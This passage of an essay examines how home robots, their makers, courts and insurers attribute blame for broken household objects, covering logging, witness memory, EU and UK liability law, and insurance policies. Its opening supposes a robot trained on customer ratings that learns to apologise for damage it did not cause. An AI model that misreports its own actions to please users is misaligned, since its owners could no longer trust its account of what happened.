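Robots can also have an incentive to take blame wrongly. Stedtler and Leventi report that people preferred robots that blamed themselves after a mistake to robots that blamed the person or the team. A company that trained its robot on customer ratings could therefore end up with one that apologises for changes it didn't cause, such as those made by a pet.

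Stedtler and Leventi argue, on philosophical grounds and without an experiment, that blame often follows social position as well as conduct, and that when robots fail, people may expect groups who already do most of the care and repair work to make up for it. They concentrate on gender. In a home, the person most exposed to wrongful blame might be a paid cleaner or carer, who has less power than the owner to dispute the robot's record. They also cite research in which people revised their blame when given new evidence, but showed more bias against outsiders when they didn't have to justify it. This is a good reason for the robot to show its evidence whenever it names someone.

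### What a wrong answer teaches the robot

Wrong attributions also affect what the robot does next. In a 1948 experiment, B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight developed a habit, such as turning in circles, as if it produced the food. Later researchers disputed Skinner's explanation, but a robot that credits itself with other people's changes could learn false effects in much the way he described. If a resident usually comes in and switches on the light when the robot closes the dishwasher, the robot could learn that closing the dishwasher turns on the light. It would discover the mistake only if it closed the dishwasher when no one was home.

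False effects can also make the robot choose worse methods. Suppose it has two ways of gripping a mug. Grip A misses the rack 5% of the time and grip B 12%. The robot happens to use A by day, when the resident takes 30% of the mugs back out, and B at night, when everyone is asleep. It checks the rack only at the end of each job:

| | Grip A, by day | Grip B, at night |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misses | 5% | 12% |
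| Mugs missing from the rack at the check | 33.5% | 12% |
| Misses learned by a robot that always blames itself | 33.5% | 12% |
| Misses learned by a robot that always blames the resident | 0% | 0% |

The robot that blames itself switches to the worse grip, and more practice won't correct this because its estimate for grip A will settle at 33.5%. The robot that blames the resident never learns that either grip can miss.

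If the robot used both grips by day, it would still rank them correctly, at 33.5% and 38.4%. But the gap would shrink from 7 points to about 5, and the resident's removals would add noise. The robot would need about six times as many mugs to be equally sure which grip was better.

A robot that wrongly clears itself repeats its mistakes. If it reaches past a glass five times a day and knocks the glass over and breaks it 1% of the time, it will break one about every twenty days. A cat will often have been nearby, so the robot could wrongly blame the cat.

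Learning only from the cases where the cause is certain can also mislead a robot. Suppose it is sure that it broke a glass only if its force sensor registered a spike. Every breakage it records as its own will then have a spike, even if one knock in five leaves none, as in the earlier example. The robot would learn that a missing spike proves it didn't break the glass, and it would blame somebody else for each glass it broke without a spike. To avoid this, the robot could check the counter after a random selection of its reaches, whatever the sensor showed. The maker could also knock glasses deliberately in a laboratory to measure how often a knock leaves no spike.

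Residents' reactions can't replace these checks. Barnard and colleagues suggest that robots could use people's reactions to recognise that something has gone wrong, but their participants reacted less as the errors continued. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned towards Laundrobot after the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" after the fourth. A robot that relied on such reactions would mistake its owner's giving up for a sign that it was improving.

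### Who keeps the recorder

A fire or a serious fall could lead to a claim or a court case. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. A draft standard that they published with colleagues in 2022 covers sensor data, motor data and control decisions, and is meant for near misses as well as accidents. A good action log would already contain much of this, so the main gain would be a common format that investigators from outside the company could read.

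Winfield, Jirotka and others also planned to stage accidents with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. This is a good way to compare logs with witness accounts because the organisers know what happened.

The wording of a question can change what a witness remembers. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another 50 how fast when they "hit" each other. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass in the film. There was none, but 16 of the "smashed into" group remembered some, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. A robot that asks "Did you see the cat knock the glass over?" could therefore create that memory, so it is safer to ask "What did you see on the counter when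 you came in?"

A recorder doesn't have this weakness, but it can miss a very light touch. Someone in the next room may have heard the crash and know when it happened, so an investigator needs both kinds of evidence.

The company that keeps the log may also have an interest in the outcome. QuikBot, a Singapore company that runs delivery robots, has combined its robots' activity records with insurance. Its chief executive, Alan Ng, says in Computer Weekly's *QuikBot and EFGH bring real-time insurance to physical AI* that claims could take minutes instead of days because both sides would rely on "the same source of truth". But if one of its robots damages a building, QuikBot is one of those sides, and it runs the system that holds the record.

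British courts have, in effect, wrongly cleared a machine and blamed the people using it. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, largely because Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little access to the evidence they needed. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch records remotely.

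A complete recording doesn't guarantee an honest account either. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres, injuring her further. According to Cruise's recall notice, the robotaxi tried to pull over because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The vehicle had recorded the dragging, but Cruise left it out of a report to the federal road-safety regulator. In 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

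One partial safeguard is for the robot to send a short digital fingerprint of its log to the resident's phone every hour. The fingerprint is calculated from the log, so the two would no longer match if anybody later edited the log. The maker couldn't change the log unnoticed, and the resident wouldn't have to store it. This doesn't help if the robot recorded something false or if either side deletes the file.

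A home recorder would also need to record who was controlling the robot. According to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, 1X's home robot NEO does roughly 60% to 70% of its work by itself, and a human operator in California controls it for the rest using a virtual-reality headset. If NEO broke a glass while the operator was in control, "the robot did it" would be incomplete, because a person outside the home was moving its arm. Ruling out suspects by the order of events would also miss the operator, because the front door would have stayed shut.

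### What the law lets a resident see

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Someone claiming compensation must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Proving that the robot broke a television is only part of a claim, because even a well-made robot might occasionally knock something over.

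The directive makes the rest easier to prove. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with some protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that:

- the product was defective, if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use
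- the defect caused the damage, if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect
- either or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Refusing to hand over a log is now risky, but the maker only has to disclose evidence it has. If the robot deletes its log after each job to protect the household's privacy, there may be nothing to disclose. The last presumption could then help the resident, but they would still have to show, with little evidence, that a defect or its role in the damage was likely.

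The directive also covers damage with more than one cause. Suppose a defective robot leaves a vase at the edge of a shelf and someone knocks it off. The maker's liability to the owner stays the same if that person is a visitor, but the court can reduce the compensation if it is the owner and the owner was at fault. The log would therefore have to record who else was involved as well as what the robot did.

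The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, requires some machines to keep logs. If software that can change its own behaviour performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. Records of changes to safety software must remain available for five years. These records exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules, so the regulation gives residents no right to read them. A record of safety decisions might explain why a robot's arm didn't stop, but it needn't show where the robot put a mug. The regulation also excludes many household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical and radio equipment, and it isn't obvious whether a humanoid that does the dishes is a household appliance.

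Another EU law, the Data Act, is more useful to the resident. Since September 2025, it has given users of connected products a right to the data that their use generates. This covers raw readings, such as the force on the robot's arm, but generally not the conclusions the maker draws from them. A resident might get the reading that shows the spike at 14:09 but not the maker's explanation of it.

These laws don't protect households in Britain. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the claimant has to prove the defect and the causal link without the new presumptions, and can't claim for property damage of £275 or less. British owners will probably turn to an insurer first for most household damage.

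### Who pays for the television

On 29 October 2026, the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched a UK policy for humanoid robots in the home. According to *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover* (Simms, 2026), it covers damage to or theft of the robot, sudden damage the robot does to the home or belongings, and the owner's liability if it injures someone or damages their property. It also pays for recovering the robot or disabling it safely after a sudden malfunction. Adrian Flux wanted to provide "clarity on who is responsible". The Colombian broadcaster Blu Radio adds that the limit is £5,000 for some kinds of sudden damage to the home or its contents, such as a robot falling on a television, and that the broker sets each price individually.

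Ordinary home insurance can also depend on who did it. Homeprotect, a UK insurer, offers accidental damage as an optional extra. Its definition, which McNally, in *Accidental Damage Insurance*, sets out, requires that the damage was caused by the policyholder, someone who lives in the home, domestic staff, a guest, a third party such as a delivery driver, or a wild animal. Here is how the same broken television would fare, going only by that definition and the reported cover of the robot policy:

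| Who broke the television | Homeprotect's definition | UK robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| The resident, a guest or the cleaner | Included | Not included |
| A fox | Included | Not included |
| The robot | Not on the list | Included, up to £5,000 |
| The cat | Not on the list | Not included |

A household might be paid if a fox broke the television but not if the cat did, though the full terms of the home or robot policy could change this. A resident with only the robot policy would have a financial reason to blame the robot, and one with only the home policy would have a financial reason to clear it.

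An insurance claim also needs less than 95% certainty. In an English civil dispute, the policyholder has to show that the loss more likely than not falls within the cover, so just above 50% is enough. If the robot is 90% likely to be the cause, the resident should win the claim, even though a cautious check would leave the entry open. An insurer could use a bare "undetermined" to justify not paying, which is another reason to record the probabilities.

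Attribution already affects prices in car insurance. The US insurer Lemonade charges about 50% less per mile when Tesla's driving software is in use, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*. With the owner's permission, Lemonade uses Tesla's data to separate the miles driven by software from those driven by a person. This is much easier than working out who moved what in a kitchen, where a robot and a resident can both be moving things at once, because the car's data only has to show whether the software was on.

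In some places, tracing damage to a robot could mean that insurance doesn't cover it. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk from Autonomous Robots* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. These are mainly business policies, so the exclusions would affect a cleaning company that brings a robot into someone's home before they affected the homeowner. The article also notes that a single incident can lead to disputes over which failure caused the loss, even if contracts divide the duties between companies. Garlick's *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* describes brokers facing a similar question about which policy should cover a loss.

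In *Intelligent no-fault insurance for robots*, David Levy returns to an idea from 2012 that could avoid some of these arguments. Every robot's owner would have to buy no-fault insurance along with the robot, which would stop working if the owner stopped paying the premiums. An injured person could then receive compensation without having to establish whether the maker, the owner or a software supplier was at fault. But someone would still have to show that the robot, rather than the cat, had knocked over the television.
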